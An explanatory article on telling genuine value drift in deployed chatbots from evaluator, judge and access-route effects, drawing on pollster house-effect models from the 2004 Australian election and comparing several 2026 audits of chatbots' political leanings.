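# Telling real value drift in deployed AI models from evaluator and prompt effects

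## What a claim of value drift says, and what can imitate it

Value drift in an AI model is a change over time in how the model tends to answer questions on politics, morality and other contested matters. Researchers, journalists and companies look for it in chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by asking the same questions on different dates and comparing the scores. A gap between two scores is hard to interpret because the scores depend on the wording of the questions, the grader and how the auditor accessed the model, as well as on the model itself. Similarly, two opinion polls a month apart may differ because voters changed their minds or because different firms ran them.

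### What an outsider can see

Most widely used chatbots run on closed models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, defines a closed-weight model as one available only through an API (an interface that lets programs send text to the model and receive text back) or something similar. The provider keeps the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. An auditor without the weights has black-box access, which means they can only send the model questions and read its answers. Most third-party evaluations work this way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes two investigators with more access. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can read its own logs and the instructions it currently gives the model, and the model's owner can examine the weights.

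Several layers lie between a model's weights and the words on a user's screen. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the chat window, and listed nine layers at which the two routes could diverge. They controlled some of these by sending plain text, opening a fresh browser profile for each trial and switching off web search where the product allowed it. They imitated others, such as the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), by pasting in publicly circulating versions, which may be incomplete or out of date. They could not observe the serving infrastructure or the exact weights behind each reply.

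An auditor therefore interacts with the served system, meaning the model's weights together with the provider's system prompt, filters and serving settings. A model's API and its chat window can be different served systems.

### How an auditor measures a value

In an audit, a value is a stable tendency of the deployed system to answer or decide in one direction on a defined set of questions. Using the term implies nothing about inner experience. Researchers disagree about whether the usual tests find any stable tendency.

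Measuring a model's values takes questions, repeated answers, a scoring rule and an average. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, used a very simple design. They showed models a passage that starts from accepted evolutionary biology and ends in ethnonationalist conclusions about migration, and asked them to rate its scientific credibility from 0 to 100. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked it 20 to 30 times through the API and took the mean. In November 2025, GPT-4.1 gave ratings between 30 and 40, with a mean of 34.5. Every model rated a control statement of settled science near 100 and one of a refuted theory near 0, so misunderstanding the scale cannot explain why the models rated the main passage differently.

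Even with this design, the score depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.1 Chat declined to give a number in 6 of its 20 runs. Scarso and colleagues averaged the other 14 and reported 17.5. Counting each refusal as zero would have lowered the score to about 12.

Audits of political leaning usually also need a judge, which is a person or, more often, another language model that reads and scores each free-text answer. The instrument consists of the questions, prompt wording, answer format, access route and scoring method. The evaluator is the person or organisation that runs the audit, together with its whole procedure.

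### One headline and eight explanations

Suppose a headline reads, "The chatbot has moved 5 points to the right since spring." It is based on an evaluation that asked the chatbot 50 policy questions, 20 times each, in April and again in October. A judge labelled every answer left-leaning or right-leaning, and the right-leaning share rose from 45% to 50%. Any of the following could produce that result, alone or in combination.

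| What differed by October | How it could move the score | Value drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider retrained the model, or put another one behind the same name | Yes |
| System prompt | A new instruction on tone or sources changed the answers | Yes |
| Serving settings | The model reasons for less time before answering, or a filter blocks more replies | Yes |
| Question wording | October's questions mention "gun rights" where April's mentioned "gun control" | No |
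| Judge | A new judge labels as right-leaning some answers that the old one labelled left-leaning | No |
| Access route | The evaluator used the API in April and the chat window in October | No |
| Which evaluators reported | The figure is an average, and a left-reading evaluator dropped out of it | No |
| Chance | The same system happened to give a different mix of answers | No |

Providers change the parts they control, sometimes without a new model name. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, recorded that Google routed requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash from 8 October 2026. Providers also change prompts and settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding product in spring 2026 to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a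 system prompt line that capped the length of replies. Although the case concerns coding quality rather than values, it shows that such changes can be hard to detect. They reached different users on different dates, and the company at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The API was unaffected, so an outsider testing there would have found nothing.

Reasoning length also affects the values a model shows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift that its tests could otherwise detect. A provider that shortens the default reasoning length may therefore expose a tendency the model already had. This still counts as drift in the served system, because users now get different answers.

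A change in the judge can look like a change in the model, and it is easy to overlook. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes from 2023 and 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. At that rate, the share would rise by about 5 points in three months even though neither model had changed. The voters' preferences between the two answers showed no such trend in 2024, which suggests that shifting standards affect comparisons less than absolute ratings. These voters were people judging quality, but a language model used as a judge can also change when its provider updates it.

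Whether a model is accessed through the API or the chat window can matter more for its values than for its ability. Across nine tests, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 3.4 points higher through the API. The largest gap was on a sycophancy test, in which the model reads a moral dispute and then a version with the roles reversed, and loses credit if it sides with the writer both times. Averaged over seven systems, scores on this test were about 12 points better through the API than through the chat window, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score was 28 points better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) makes the underlying complaint that the API is not what chatbot users encounter.

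An average across evaluators can change because different evaluators report, even if none of their findings change. Suppose three evaluators put the right-leaning share at 35%, 45% and 55%, for an average of 45%. If the first publishes nothing in October and the other two repeat their figures, the average rises to 50%. Poll averages run a similar risk. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?*, an explainer on Nate Silver's website, warns that without a correction, the firms that publish the most polls would dominate the average.

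### Why drift belongs to the served system

Value drift means a change over time in how the served system tends to behave, whatever part of that system caused it. A definition that counted only new weights would be of little use to an outsider who cannot see the weights, and it would miss other changes that users encounter.

In late October 2025, for example, Scarso and colleagues put their credibility question to Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Through the web interface, they got ratings from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. About two weeks later the mean was 71 and the ratings hardly varied. Through the API, the mean was 24.8 both times. xAI had documented no version change, though Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. These were small exploratory rounds, and with a range of 10 to 92 it is debatable whether the October system had a stable tendency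 to drift from. But something had changed for people using the website, and a definition of drift tied to the weights might have excluded that change.

Showing that a change happened and finding its cause require different evidence. Repeating a fixed audit can show whether the answers changed. Finding the cause requires some view of the layers behind the answers, and Wang and colleagues conclude that outsiders who cannot intervene on those layers cannot tell a new model from revised instructions. Facchini audited one dated version of GPT-4.1 twice, a year apart. The prompt files from the two dates are identical to the byte, which rules out a change in wording as the cause. But Facchini could not tell from the outputs alone whether OpenAI had altered how it served the model ("version drift", in Facchini's terms) or had put a different model behind the name ("product drift"). Facchini therefore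 claims only that the answers returned under that name changed.

The cause still matters because it affects how the provider can fix the problem. A provider can remove a line from a system prompt in a day, as Anthropic did, but correcting a tendency that comes from the weights takes new training or a return to an older model.

### Error that shrinks and error that stays

Chance is the only rival explanation whose effect an auditor can reduce just by collecting more answers. For a proportion p from n independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 50% and 1,000 answers, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. Collecting four times as many answers halves it. This error is random, so it raises the score in some runs, lowers it in others, and averages out.

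Systematic error shifts results in the same direction every time. If the true right-leaning share is 50% and bias in the judge adds a constant 5 points, the audit's estimates will centre on 55%, however many answers the evaluator collects.

| Answers | Margin of error | Typical interval | How often the interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 45% to 65% | about 83% of the time |
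| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 52% to 58% | about 11% of the time |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 54% to 56% | practically never |

Scoring more items narrows the confidence interval but does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found, in simulations and in Chatbot Arena data, that conventional intervals therefore contained the right value less often as the number of items grew. Margins of error in polling can also leave out much of the real error. *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025 with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, whereas chance alone would give 5%. A reported margin of 3 points was in practice closer to 6, and Pew Research Center also estimates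 that the real margin is often about double the reported one.

A measured change between the April and October rounds has more random error than either round alone, because both rounds contribute error. With 1,000 independent answers in each round, the margin on the difference is about 4.4 points, so the hypothetical 5-point move barely exceeds it. But asking 50 questions 20 times each does not give 1,000 independent answers. Claude Opus 4 returned exactly 25 in all 20 of its API runs on the credibility question, and in such a case the auditor learns no more from 20 runs than from one. If the 50 questions are treated as a sample of all the policy questions someone might ask, the margin is closer to 14 points in each round, though asking the same 50 questions in both rounds removes much of that error from the comparison.

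A systematic error of 5 points in both waves cancels when the evaluator subtracts April's score from October's. But if the bias was zero in April and 5 points in October, the evaluator will report a shift in a model that has not changed. A biased instrument can therefore still track change if its bias stays constant, and much of the work of checking a drift claim is establishing that it did.

### The comparison with pollsters

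Pollsters call the steady part of this error a house effect. It is the systematic amount by which one pollster's results, or one evaluator's, differ from the quantity they set out to measure. *How to rig a polling average* puts the usual size at 2 or 3 points on a single proportion. House effects need not come from partisanship, and according to *estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* (2020), there is no reason to read most of them that way. Methods for separating them from real movement in opinion are well developed. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign*, did so for five series of Australian polls in 2004. In this comparison, an evaluator corresponds to a pollster and the served system to the electorate. The comparison is weakest when estimates have to be checked against a true value. *how pollsters affect poll results* (2008)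 notes that estimating a house effect is not hard, but knowing where zero should lie is very hard, and that the ideal standard is the election result. Pollsters eventually get that result. No equivalent result reveals a model's true values, so when evaluators disagree about where a chatbot stands, they cannot use one to tell which of them was off, or whether they all were.

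## Australian election polls in 2004: estimating each pollster's bias

The political scientist Simon Jackman used the result of the Australian federal election of 9 October 2004 to estimate how far off each pollster had been. Australian voters rank the candidates. The headline figure in most polls is the two-party-preferred vote, which is the share of voters who rank the Coalition (the Liberal and National parties, then in government) above Labor, whoever their first choice was. Jackman gathered 66 polls of this figure, covering more than 72,000 interviews by five organisations over 114 days.

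The lowest poll put the Coalition at 42% and the highest at 54%, a range of 12 points. In the 22 elections from 1949 to 2001, the Coalition's actual share had stayed within a range of about 10 points. Either opinion swung more in four months than it had in half a century, or much of the disagreement between polls came from the pollsters.

### Pooling two polls

Single polls are too small to detect the changes in support that campaigns usually produce. Jackman calculated that a pollster would need about 65,000 respondents in each of two polls to have a 95% chance of detecting a real change of 1 point. Most media polls have 1,000 to 1,500. The obvious remedy is to combine polls, and Jackman begins with an example.

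Firm A interviews 1,400 people and puts the Coalition at 53%, with a margin of error of 2.6 points. At about the same time, firm B interviews 2,500 people and gets 50%, with a margin of 2.0 points. A simple average would be 51.5%, but B's poll is larger and deserves more weight. The standard method weights each poll by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, and the margin of error is 1.96 times as large.)

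A's standard error is 1.33 points and B's is 1.00, so their precisions are about 0.56 and 1.00. A therefore gets 36% of the weight and B gets 64%:

0.36 × 53 + 0.64 × 50 = 51.1

The precisions sum to 1.56, so the pooled figure has a standard error of √(1/1.56) = 0.80 points. Its margin of error is just over 1.5 points, smaller than either poll's, and its 95% interval runs from 49.5% to 52.6%.

Pooling works only if neither poll is biased. It weights the biases the same way as the results, so the pooled bias is 0.36 times A's plus 0.64 times B's. Biases in opposite directions partly cancel. But suppose both polls are biased 3 points too low and the Coalition's real share is 54.1%. Firm A's interval, from 50.4% to 55.6%, contains the real share. The pooled interval is narrower, so the analyst would be more confident in it, but it misses the real share.

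The 2004 polls showed clear signs of pollster bias. Jackman found that differences between firms accounted for 41% of the variation in the polls' results, while a curve fitted to the polls' dates alone explained about 1%.

### The model line by line

Jackman's model estimates the firms' biases and the movement of opinion together. It has four lines, in which the sign ~ means "has the distribution":

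yᵢ ~ Normal(αₜ + δⱼ, σᵢ²)

αₜ ~ Normal(αₜ₋₁, ω²)

α₁ ~ Uniform(0.4, 0.6)

α₁₁₄ = 0.5274

In the top line, yᵢ is the Coalition's share in poll i, which firm j conducted on day t. The real share of voters who favoured the Coalition that day is αₜ, which nobody observes directly. The firm's house effect, δⱼ, is constant for the whole campaign, and σᵢ is the poll's standard error. If the real share is 52% and a firm's house effect is −3 points, its polls should average 49%, though individual results will vary by chance.

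The next line models opinion as a random walk, in which support on any day equals support the day before plus a random step. The typical size of a step is ω, which Jackman estimated from the data but capped at 1 percentage point. Because the steps are small, a poll on Monday also helps estimate support on Sunday and Wednesday. This makes it possible to estimate about 120 unknown numbers from 66 polls: a level of support for each day, five house effects and ω.

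The third line sets a starting range. Before seeing any polls, Jackman assumed only that support on 18 June lay between 40% and 60%.

The last line fixes support on election day at the official result. The state totals in the Australian Electoral Commission's *2004 Federal Election House of Representatives Two Party Preferred By State* (2005) add up to 6,179,130 votes for the Coalition out of 11,715,132, or 52.74%. This known value is the anchor that lets an analyst separate bias from the quantity measured.

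Newspoll, one of the five firms, shows how the election result anchors the estimates. Its last poll before the election, of 2,500 people, put the Coalition at 50%. Support reached 52.74% on election day and could move only in small steps, so it must have been close to that level when Newspoll was interviewing. Newspoll's figure was therefore nearly 3 points too low. If its house effect was constant, its July polls need the same correction, and once corrected they help to estimate support in July.

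Jackman estimated daily support, house effects and step size together by Bayesian simulation. The simulation drew 25,000 combinations of these values, and combinations that agreed better with the polls and the assumptions appeared more often. Each estimate is an average over the combinations, and each 95% interval leaves out the highest 2.5% and the lowest 2.5% of values.

### What the model found

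The table gives Jackman's estimates in percentage points. A negative number means that the firm underestimated the Coalition.

| Organisation | Main method | Two-party-preferred bias | 95% interval | First-preference bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | Telephone | 0.1 | −2.0 to 1.8 | 0.4 |
| ACNielsen | Telephone | −1.1 | −2.8 to 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Newspoll | Telephone | −2.9 | −4.6 to −1.2 | −1.4 |
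| Roy Morgan | Face to face | −4.9 | −6.6 to −3.2 | −3.7 |
| ANU/ninemsn | Internet, self-selected | −5.7 | −7.3 to −4.2 | −6.0 |
| Average of the five | | −2.8 | −4.3 to −1.2 | −2.0 |

The biases vary with the method of interview, but the method may not be their cause. People chose whether to take part in the ANU/ninemsn internet poll, so the data cannot separate the effects of internet polling and self-selection. Some of the bias also arose after the interviews. Newspoll and Morgan did worse on the two-party figure than on first preferences, and Jackman attributes part of this to how firms allocated the later preferences of minor-party supporters. Galaxy, for instance, used the pattern from the 2001 election. A firm can therefore have one house effect on first preferences and another on a figure it calculates from them.

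The differences between firms are known more precisely than the wide intervals suggest, because most of the uncertainty is shared. The interval for the average of the five estimates is about as wide as the interval for a single firm, whereas independent errors would have made it less than half as wide. The shared uncertainty is about the overall level of support in the weeks before the election, and an error in that level would shift all five estimates up or down together. Jackman could therefore put the probability that Morgan's bias was larger than the telephone polls' at more than 99%.

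After correction for house effects, the polls showed a modest rise in support for the Coalition, from an estimated 50.6% when the government announced the election on 29 August to 52.7% at the end of the campaign. Most of the rise came early. The model gave a 97.7% probability that the Coalition had gained support. In the second-last week, the pooled estimate for each day was about as precise as a poll of 3,000 people.

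De Stefano, Pauli and Torelli, in *Preelectoral Polls Variability*, object that anchoring to the election result requires strong assumptions about how preferences change over time. Suppose 2% of voters had moved to the Coalition on the final day, after every firm had finished interviewing. A model that allows only small daily changes in support would attribute most of that swing to pollster bias, and all five firms would look too favourable to Labor. The objection applies much more to the average bias than to the differences between firms. ACNielsen's final poll had the Coalition at 54% and Newspoll's had it at 50%, and a swing after both polls could not explain that gap.

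### Why the model needs an anchor

Without the election result, the polls cannot determine the level of support. The model predicts each poll from the sum αₜ + δⱼ, and for any constant c:

αₜ + δⱼ = (αₜ + c) + (δⱼ − c)

Adding a constant c to support on every day and subtracting it from every house effect leaves all the predictions unchanged. Both versions fit the polls equally well, and more polls do not help distinguish them.

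Jackman estimates that on 29 August the Coalition's support was 50.6% and Newspoll's bias was −2.9 points, so his model predicts a Newspoll result of 47.7%. If we subtract 2.8 points from support throughout the campaign and add 2.8 to every pollster's bias, support on 29 August becomes 47.8% and Newspoll's bias becomes −0.1, but the prediction is still 47.7%. Galaxy then overestimates the Coalition by 2.9 points, and the Coalition ends the campaign on 49.9%, just short of a majority. Only the official count rules out this second set of estimates, because both sets predict the same poll results.

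Surveys of voter turnout have the same problem, because people overstate how often they vote. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) includes a term for this exaggeration, but survey data alone are not enough to separate it from actual turnout. Official totals provide the actual turnout, and the term then accounts for the amount by which the survey exceeds it.

As long as house effects stay constant, changes over time do not depend on the anchor, because c cancels:

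(α₁₁₄ + c) − (α₇₃ + c) = α₁₁₄ − α₇₃

In both versions, the Coalition gains 2.1 points between day 73 (29 August) and the election, from 50.6 to 52.7 in one and from 47.8 to 49.9 in the other.

A new firm can still shift a simple average. The ANU/ninemsn poll began on 12 September, and given the biases in the table, adding it to an average of the other four firms would have lowered the Coalition's figure by about 0.7 points. The model avoids this because the polls overlap in time. When two firms poll on the same days, the gap between their results shows the difference between their biases, even if neither bias is known.

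### Assuming that the biases average to zero

An analyst following a campaign does not yet have an election result to compare the polls with. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) lists other ways to estimate house effects: from their presumed causes, from a firm's record in past races, or from an assumption that the polls' net lean is zero or some other chosen value. Assuming zero, often called the sum-to-zero constraint, is convenient because it sets c immediately and doesn't require firms' past records. Jackman used it in a version of the paper written before the election.

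The 2004 result contradicted the assumption that the pollsters' biases average to zero. Their average bias was −2.8 points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero. Leaving out the two worst performers would have helped, since the three telephone firms averaged −1.3 points, but nobody could have been sure before the election which two firms to leave out.

One or two extreme firms affect the median less than the mean. Mark the Ballot's *Bayesian Aggregation*, which describes an Australian blog's model for the 2028 election, sets the median house effect to zero for this reason and calls the choice "somewhat ad hoc". This would not have helped in 2004, because four of the five firms erred in the same direction. The median firm was Newspoll, at −2.9.

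The polls for the 2025 Australian election erred in the opposite direction. Goot, in *The polls*, compared the ten final national polls with the result and found that all of them had underestimated Labor's two-party vote, by 2.9 points on average. Labor won 55.2%, and the highest estimate was 53%. A model that set the average bias to zero would have overestimated Labor's vote by about 3 points in 2004 and underestimated it by about 3 points in 2025.

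Jackman proposed using the 2004 estimates to correct each firm's polls at the next election. This relies on house effects lasting from one election to the next, and the evidence for that is mixed. Free Range Stats' *State-space modelling of the Australian 2007 federal election* (2017) replicated Jackman's later analysis of polls from 2004 to 2007, which was anchored at both elections. Morgan's face-to-face polls still overstated Labor's first-preference vote, by an estimated 2.7 points. The other firms' effects were small enough that their intervals included zero. A large bias may persist, but relying on it is risky. Australian polls had more often leaned towards Labor, and correcting for that history in 2025 would have made the error worse.

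### Partial pooling

Some firms publish only one or two polls, so a large deviation in their results may be chance rather than bias. De Stefano and colleagues studied the 2013 Italian election, in which 14 pollsters produced 89 polls, between 1 and 19 each. Treating each firm's average deviation as its house effect would exaggerate the effects for firms with few polls, but ignoring house effects would discard good evidence about the other firms.

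Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It treats the house effects as members of a group:

δⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

Here τ (tau) is the typical size of a house effect, and the model estimates it from how much the firms differ. Jackman's model also gave house effects a normal distribution centred on zero, but with a fixed spread of 7.5 points, wide enough to have little influence on the estimates. If the firms mostly agree, the estimated τ is small, and the model discounts an unusual result from one of them more heavily.

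If a firm's raw deviation is d, with standard error s, its estimated house effect is:

d × τ² / (s² + τ²)

Rafalab's *Hierarchical Models*, a chapter from a statistics textbook, uses the same weighting to combine a poll average with a prior expectation. Suppose a firm's polls run 8 points above the estimated level of support, with a standard error of 4, and τ is also 4. The multiplier is 16 / (16 + 16) = 0.5, so the estimate of the firm's bias shrinks from +8 to +4. Because τ equals the standard error, the formula attributes half of the deviation to bias and half to chance.

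With more polls the standard error falls and the firm keeps more of its deviation:

| Standard error of the raw deviation | Share kept | Estimated house effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 20% | +1.6 |
| 4 points | 50% | +4.0 |
| 2 points | 80% | +6.4 |
| 1 point | 94% | +7.5 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many polls if the errors in a firm's polls are independent, but in practice they may not be. The American model behind *estimated house effects biases of pre election surveys from different pollsters* gives each poll an error beyond sampling, because something particular to the interview days can affect every answer. Simple averaging leaves this error out, which makes estimates of house effects look more precise than they are.

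Because of shrinkage, a house effect near zero can mean either that the firm is unbiased or that there is too little data. De Stefano and colleagues found a small effect for the firm Ipsos in 2006, but that could be because Ipsos had published few polls. Tecnè had the smallest effects in 2013 and published two to four times as many polls as most of its rivals. The model therefore shrank Tecnè's estimates less, so the evidence that it stayed close to the group is much stronger.

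Partial pooling would have changed the 2004 Australian estimates little. The five house effects had a spread of about 2.5 points and standard errors of less than 1 point, so by a rough calculation each would have moved only about a tenth of the way towards the group average.

The zero in the formula is also an assumption. As Rafalab's chapter explains, a distribution centred on zero implies that for every firm that favours one party, another favours its opponent. In a model without an anchor, this has almost the same effect as the sum-to-zero constraint. It pulls firms towards the middle of the group, which is the wrong place if the group as a whole is biased. Forecasters therefore often add a separate term for error common to all pollsters. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) does this alongside house effects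 centred on zero.

### When a pollster changes its method

These calculations all assume that a firm's house effect stays the same. At a referee's suggestion, Jackman asked each of the five organisations whether it had changed its procedures during the campaign, and all said no. But Morgan switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews for its last poll, and the model used one house effect for both methods. Jackman later estimated them separately and found that Morgan's face-to-face polls overstated Labor's first-preference vote by 2.7 points and its telephone polls by only 0.8. The switch could therefore by itself look like a loss of about 2 points for Labor.

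Measuring change in support depends on constant house effects. If every firm's bias could vary freely from day to day, an analyst could add any amount to support on a given day, subtract the same amount from every house effect that day, and fit the polls equally well. A rise in support would then be indistinguishable from a simultaneous shift in every firm's bias. Telling the two apart requires that either one firm's method or the group's average bias stay fixed.

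If one firm changes its method on a known date and the others do not, the model can estimate the effect of the change. In 2017 the New Zealand pollster Reid Research began taking a quarter of its sample online, having previously interviewed only by landline telephone. Free Range Stats' *Time-varying house effects in New Zealand political polls* (2017) added a step to the firm's house effect:

expected result = real support + usual house effect + step × m

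The value of m is 1 for the firm's polls in 2017 and 0 for its earlier ones. The estimated step was about +1.5 points for the National Party, with a plausible range of 0 to 3, and about −1 point for Labour. Someone who followed only this firm's polls might have mistaken these steps for changes in voter support. The estimate depends on the other pollsters, whose house effects the model held constant. If every pollster had moved online in the same month, the model could not have separated the step from a change in opinion.

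Firms do not always announce such changes. In December 2017, Newspoll changed how it allocated the preferences of people who supported One Nation, a minor right-wing party, but *The Australian*, which published the poll, kept telling readers that the figures used preferences from the 2016 election. Bonham (2018), an Australian election analyst, found the change from published numbers. Newspoll reported first preferences as well as a two-party figure, so Bonham could calculate a two-party figure from the first preferences, using the 2016 preferences, and compare it with the published one. Excluding the first three polls after the 2016 election, the published figure favoured the Coalition by an average of 0.11 points more than the calculated one until early December, and by an average of 0.77 points more after that.

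Rounding could produce a gap of that size in a single poll. Bonham simulated 2,150 polls with the old method, and 8% of them had a gap of more than 0.7 points in the Coalition's favour. Newspoll had produced such gaps in seven of its last eight polls. That would happen by chance about once in 10 million tries, or perhaps once in 100,000 after allowing for complications the simulation left out. The company that ran Newspoll then said it used preferences from "recent elections", in the plural. Bonham thought the new method reasonable, and possibly better than the old one, but objected to the lack of disclosure.

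Mark the Ballot's *Newspoll adjustment* (2018) measured how the change had affected a poll average by treating Newspoll's later polls as a new firm's. The old series had a house effect of −0.83 points for the Coalition and the new one +0.17, a shift of 1 point. The Coalition's estimated recovery from its low point fell only from 0.9 to 0.8 points, because the other firms' polls had kept the average roughly in place. The whole trend line also moved up or down slightly, mostly because the model required the house effects to sum to zero and there was now one more of them. The line's level therefore depended on how many series the analyst had defined.

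Starting a new series leaves fewer polls from which to estimate the firm's new house effect. Newspoll changed its treatment of One Nation preferences again in February 2025, less than three months before the election, and this time announced the change. In *From whom the preferences flow*, Brent (2025) estimated the effect at 0.2 to 0.3 points. An analyst cannot measure a change that small from a few months of polls, and might do better to adjust the figures directly or keep the polls as one series.

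Mark the Ballot now checks for unannounced changes in every pollster with more than five polls. The checks compare a firm's results with the model's predictions and flag single results that are too far out, clusters of recent outliers, changes in scatter, and shifts in the average difference from earlier to later polls. They can detect a firm that moves away from the others, but if most firms change in the same way at once, the trend line moves with them and the checks may miss the change.

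## Audits of chatbots' politics in 2026: different evaluators, different answers

Evaluators of chatbots usually ask different systems different questions, so their results can disagree even if nobody has made a mistake. The five Australian pollsters of 2004 were all trying to measure the same quantity, which is why a lasting gap between two pollsters' results was a sign of bias.

Four audits from 2026 show how far apart the results can be. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) had six models write texts on Swedish election issues. Only Grok stood out, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The research group Convovo made two models choose candidates in American elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on the group's published data and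 code, found that GPT chose the Democrat in 97% of the answers that named a major-party candidate, while Grok chose the Republican in 92%. A Princeton University group sent election questions through ordinary users' ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through political role play, and seven came out on the left and Grok slightly on the right.

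| Evaluator | Question form | Access route | Judge | Scale | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Writing tasks on 107 Swedish policy proposals | API, through the reseller OpenRouter | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large 2512, GPT Chat Latest, Grok 4.3 |
| Convovo | "Who should I vote for?", with an order to name one candidate | API, with web search | None for slant: code matched names to a candidate list, and people settled unclear cases | Share of answers choosing each party | GPT-6.1 Sol, Grok 4.7 |
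| Algorithms+Elections Project | Questions on candidates, policy, local news and how to vote | Users' own ChatGPT accounts | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 | −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) | ChatGPT, as each user received it |
| Khetan and Khetan | 20 role-play scenarios, each in four stages | API, through OpenRouter | Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −100 (right) to +100 (left) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3.2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-mini, Grok-4.1, a Llama model, two versions of Qwen-3-235b |

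No two of these audits share a question or a documented model version. A positive score means Republican in the Princeton audit but left-wing in PoliticsBench.

### Forced choices and open answers

Convovo ran its test on 21 October 2026, two weeks before the American midterm elections. Its prompt named a race, such as a state's Senate election, but not the candidates or their parties. It asked whom to vote for and told the model to name one person, not to hedge or only set out both sides. Convovo sent the prompt three times for each of 479 races for Congress and governor, which gave 1,437 answers per model.

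The published percentages leave out many of these answers. GPT refused 313 times and named a Democrat or a Republican 1,111 times, choosing the Democrat in 1,082 of those answers (97.4%). Grok refused 375 times and named a major-party candidate 1,038 times, choosing the Republican in 952 (91.7%). As shares of each model's 1,437 answers, the figures fall to 75% and 66%. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) wrongly presented the Grok figure as a share of races. The denominator also matters for tracking change, because a model that starts refusing in some races can move the percentage without changing its choice in any of the others.

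A forced choice records which way a model leans but not how far. Suppose a model's lean in each race could be scored on a scale from −3 to +3, and the scores are normally distributed, averaging 0.2 points towards the Democrat with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model would pick the Democrat about 98% of the time. So would a model with an average lean of 2 points and a standard deviation of 1. Convovo's 97% is therefore good evidence that GPT's lean was consistent across races, but weak evidence of how strong that lean was.

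Bruinsma and colleagues allowed the models to write balanced texts. They combined each policy proposal with 77 writing tasks drawn from real users' requests, such as a policy brief, a press release or a tweet. The judge sorted each text into one of five categories, from arguing only for the proposal to arguing only against it, or marked the text as a refusal. Without an instruction to take a side, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues. The judge can class a text with a small lean as balanced, so a single model could produce both this result and Convovo's.

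The models' stance also depended heavily on instructions. When the researchers asked for texts calling a proposal a good idea, on average between 83% and 93% of each model's texts supported it. When they asked for the opposite, at least 97% opposed it.

Role play falls between the two designs. Khetan and Khetan's scenarios begin with a conflict, such as a proposal for a halfway house in the neighbourhood, then add competing loyalties, a deadline and an outcome that involved some loss. The judges rated how firmly each model committed, from 0 for no stance to 5 for a strong stance with a promise to act. Responses averaged 3.1 for direct political questions and 4.5 for the staged scenarios. From the first stage to the fourth, the average political score moved only 0.6 points on the 200-point scale, although Grok's moved 8 points to the right. In this audit, pressure mostly made models firmer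 in the positions they already expressed. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that those positions may partly belong to the character the model was playing.

Chatbots can also give one-sided answers when they are free to answer at length. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes a test that used researchers' questions on contentious American issues. The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, and every model leaned left, including Grok. The Swedish study found that a GPT model was mostly balanced. The two tests differed in country, language, topics and task, and any of these could explain the different results.

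### Where the middle lies

The claim that most models sit in the middle of Swedish politics is based on how far their positions are from those of the parties. Bruinsma and colleagues gave each model a position between −2 and +2 on every issue by averaging its texts. For 97 of the issues, they took the parties' positions from Swedish voter guides, as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions. The Social Democrats, a centre-left party, were nearest to all six models, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52. But Grok was almost as close to the Moderates, the conservative party of the prime minister, and no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for the number of comparisons.

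A model that wrote only balanced texts would also appear in the middle. It would score 0 on every issue, and because no party ever scores 0, its distance from each party would be between 1 and 2. The nearest party would be the one with the mildest positions. All the distances in the study are between 1.45 and 1.92, so they may reflect balanced writing much more than agreement with any party.

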